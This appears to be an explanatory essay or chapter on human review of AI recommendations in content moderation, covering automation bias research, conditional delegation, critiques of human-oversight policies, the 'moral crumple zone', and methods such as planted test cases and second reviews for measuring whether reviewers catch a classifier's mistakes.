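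Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how time pressure affected 28 trained pathology experts using AI. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI, and had a time limit for half of the images. The AI improved their results overall. The researchers counted it as automation bias when an expert abandoned a correct estimate for wrong AI advice, which happened at a rate of about 7%. This was no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. Experts with more experience depended less on the AI.

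Telling reviewers that a decision matters may not be enough to make them correct the AI. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer to wrong advice more often.

Small details of the task can also affect whether reviewers correct the AI. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions reports. Half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group missed more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference.

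Many moderation tools could create the same problem by asking for a written reason only when a moderator rejects a recommendation. Asking for a reason for both decisions or for neither would remove the incentive to agree.

### Conditional delegation

In all these experiments, a person judges one item at a time. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Vivian Lai and five colleagues tested an alternative in which people decide beforehand where a model may act alone. They had already let a version of their classifier report toxic comments on a subreddit, but the moderators there asked them to shut it down because of the false positives.

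In this method, a person searches for a word and reads comments that contain it, along with how the model classified them. If the classifications look reliable, the person adds the word to a list. The software then acts on a comment only if it contains a listed word and the model classifies it as toxic. An ordinary AutoModerator rule would act on every comment with that word.

In an invented example, 1,000 comments contain "idiot" and 400 of them are toxic. A keyword rule that flags all 1,000 has a precision of 40%. If the model marks 300 of the comments and 270 of those are toxic, the delegated rule has a precision of 90% but misses the other 130 toxic comments.

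The method also makes very common words useful. "You" worked well for delegation on Wikipedia comments, though it would be absurd as a keyword rule, because the model was good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

Lai and colleagues recruited 240 crowdworkers and divided them into eight groups. Four groups worked with about 23,000 Wikipedia comments similar to those that the model had learned from. The other four worked with about 22,000 Reddit comments, which were less familiar to it. For each collection, the groups had different tools:

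- One group wrote ordinary keyword rules without the model.
- A second group saw the model's verdicts.
- A third also saw the words behind each verdict, highlighted in the comment.
- A fourth had all of this and a list of the 15 words that the model relied on most often.

Each participant had to write at least ten rules. They earned a bonus of ten cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules caught and lost ten cents for every 100 acceptable ones.

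The model was more precise with people's rules than without them on both collections. Delegation also beat ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia comments, but not on Reddit comments, because the model was too weak there. Even at a threshold of 0.93, only 58% of the Reddit comments it flagged were toxic.

Explanations did not make the rules more precise. The list of frequent words helped people write rules faster, but on Reddit their sets of rules were less precise than those written without the model. Participants seem to have copied words from the list, including a common swear word that Reddit users often use harmlessly. So automation bias can affect the people who write the rules as well as those who review cases.

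Lai's team measured precision and paid little attention to toxic comments that the rules didn't cover. The participants were also not moderators, who might choose better words for their own communities. Conditional delegation makes good use of scarce attention because rules written in an hour can apply to thousands of comments. A bad rule will affect just as many, so rules still need checking after they are written.

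### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Some critics object to using human review as a safeguard at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that they often can't. He also argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work gives people a "false sense of security" and makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm. The agency and the company that sold the software can then avoid responsibility by pointing to the human reviewer.

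A platform whose classifier often removed harmless posts in Arabic could likewise reply to critics that a person approves every removal. The statement could be true even if the reviewers rarely caught a mistake, and it would draw attention away from the classifier.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

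Human oversight sometimes works, as it did in the experiment on default judgments. That result weakens any claim that people can't correct AI, but it fits well with Green's proposal that agencies produce this kind of evidence before they rely on reviewers.

A better reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors in a queue. An appeal, for example, can give the reviewer information that the software didn't have, so poor results from people who merely approve recommendations are weak evidence against human appeals. Green's proposal would also be too much work for a volunteer forum that wants a spam filter. The forum could still test its reviewers before telling members that a person checks every removal.

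### Elish's "moral crumple zone"

Madeleine Elish looks at what happens to the reviewer after a failure. She describes a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises an essay of hers, mentions the fatal Uber crash of 2018. Uber's self-driving cars were back on public roads within months, and prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not the company.

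*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who must check a medical chatbot's recommendations. If the chatbot recommends a harmful drug and the nurse misses it, the nurse gets the blame. According to *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which discusses military operators, people end up in this position when they must decide too fast, have the wrong information or have learned to trust a system that seemed to need little supervision.

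All three conditions can apply to a moderator who has a few seconds for each recommendation. The moderator didn't choose the threshold or the workload, but the log shows their name. Wikipedia patrollers face a milder version of this. A flag makes them much more likely to revert an edit, and the revert is attributed only to them.

People don't always blame the human, however. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) describes experiments with stories about a car that a person and a computer controlled together. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The second result supports Elish and is the one that matters for moderation, because when a moderator approves a wrongful removal that the AI recommended, both have made a mistake.

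A community can also excuse reviewers too easily. The Uber driver had been looking away from the road, and a moderator who had plenty of time but approved everything unread deserves some blame. Bovens's idea of holding individuals responsible in proportion to what they did seems right. To apply it, a community would need to record how much time the moderator had and what the screen showed.

### What a 3% overturn rate can mean

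Platforms often have only one number to show that their reviewers are working, the overturn rate. Suppose that software recommends 1,000 removals to each of two teams, and that neither team ever rejects a correct recommendation:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers reject | 30 | 30 |
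| Overturn rate | 3% | 3% |
| Share of mistakes caught | 100% | 30% |
| Wrongful removals that remain | 0 | 70 |

A team with good software and excellent reviewers can have the same overturn rate as a team with worse software and reviewers who miss most of the software's mistakes.

Agudo and colleagues report a similar disagreement rate, 3.2%, for a real system, RisCanvi, which Catalonia uses to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest that officials defer to it too much, but they don't prove it, since a high-risk prisoner may still not reoffend.

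**Planted test cases** can distinguish the two teams. The community adds 100 acceptable posts to each queue, labelled as recommended removals like the rest. Team A should reject nearly all of these recommendations and Team B about 30. The community can then estimate the software's total mistakes by dividing each team's 30 rejections of real recommendations by the share of planted cases that team caught, which gives about 30 for Team A and 100 for Team B. With only 100 planted cases, Team B's true catch rate could be from about 22% to 40%, so between about 45 and 106 wrongful removals could remain, and even the lower figure would be a serious problem.

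The planted cases need to be as hard to catch as the software's real mistakes. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. If Team B's reviewers caught 82% of easy planted cases, the community would estimate that about seven wrongful removals remained, when 70 actually remained. The test should also include real violations so that a reviewer can't pass by rejecting every recommendation.

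PsyPost describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers graded student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. The researchers told some teachers that the score came from AI and others that it came from a colleague. A community could label deliberately wrong recommendations in the same two ways to learn whether its moderators trust AI too much or don't check anyone's work.

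**Independent second reviews** don't require known answers. A second moderator judges a random sample of the removals the first moderator approved, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. In a sample of 200 from each team, an accurate second moderator would find no wrongful removals for Team A and about 14 for Team B.

If the second reviewer judges all 1,000 posts, the overlap between the mistakes the two reviewers catch is also informative. Suppose Team B's second reviewer also catches 30 of the 100 mistakes, independently of the first. The two would be expected to catch nine of the same mistakes, which gives an estimated total of 30 × 30 ÷ 9 = 100. In Team A, both would catch the same 30, so the estimated total would be 30 × 30 ÷ 30 = 30.

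This calculation fails if both reviewers miss the same difficult posts. If Team B's 100 mistakes included 30 that anyone would notice and 70 that nobody would, the overlap would be 30 and Team B would look like Team A. Software used as the second reviewer could have the same problem. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), three language models all agreed on 143 possible cases of hate speech, and 31 of those decisions were wrong. The mistakes were more common on posts that human moderators disagreed about.

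Having several people review the same post can still improve accuracy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) compared professional reviewers' decisions with those of experts in two policy areas. A majority vote of three reviewers scored higher than a single review on F1, which combines precision and recall, by 3.4 points in one area and 2.7 in the other. The gain is modest for three times the work, so extra reviews make more sense for a sample of posts than for every post.

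Successful appeals are a good source of planted cases because they come from real mistakes by the software, some of which a moderator missed when approving the removal.
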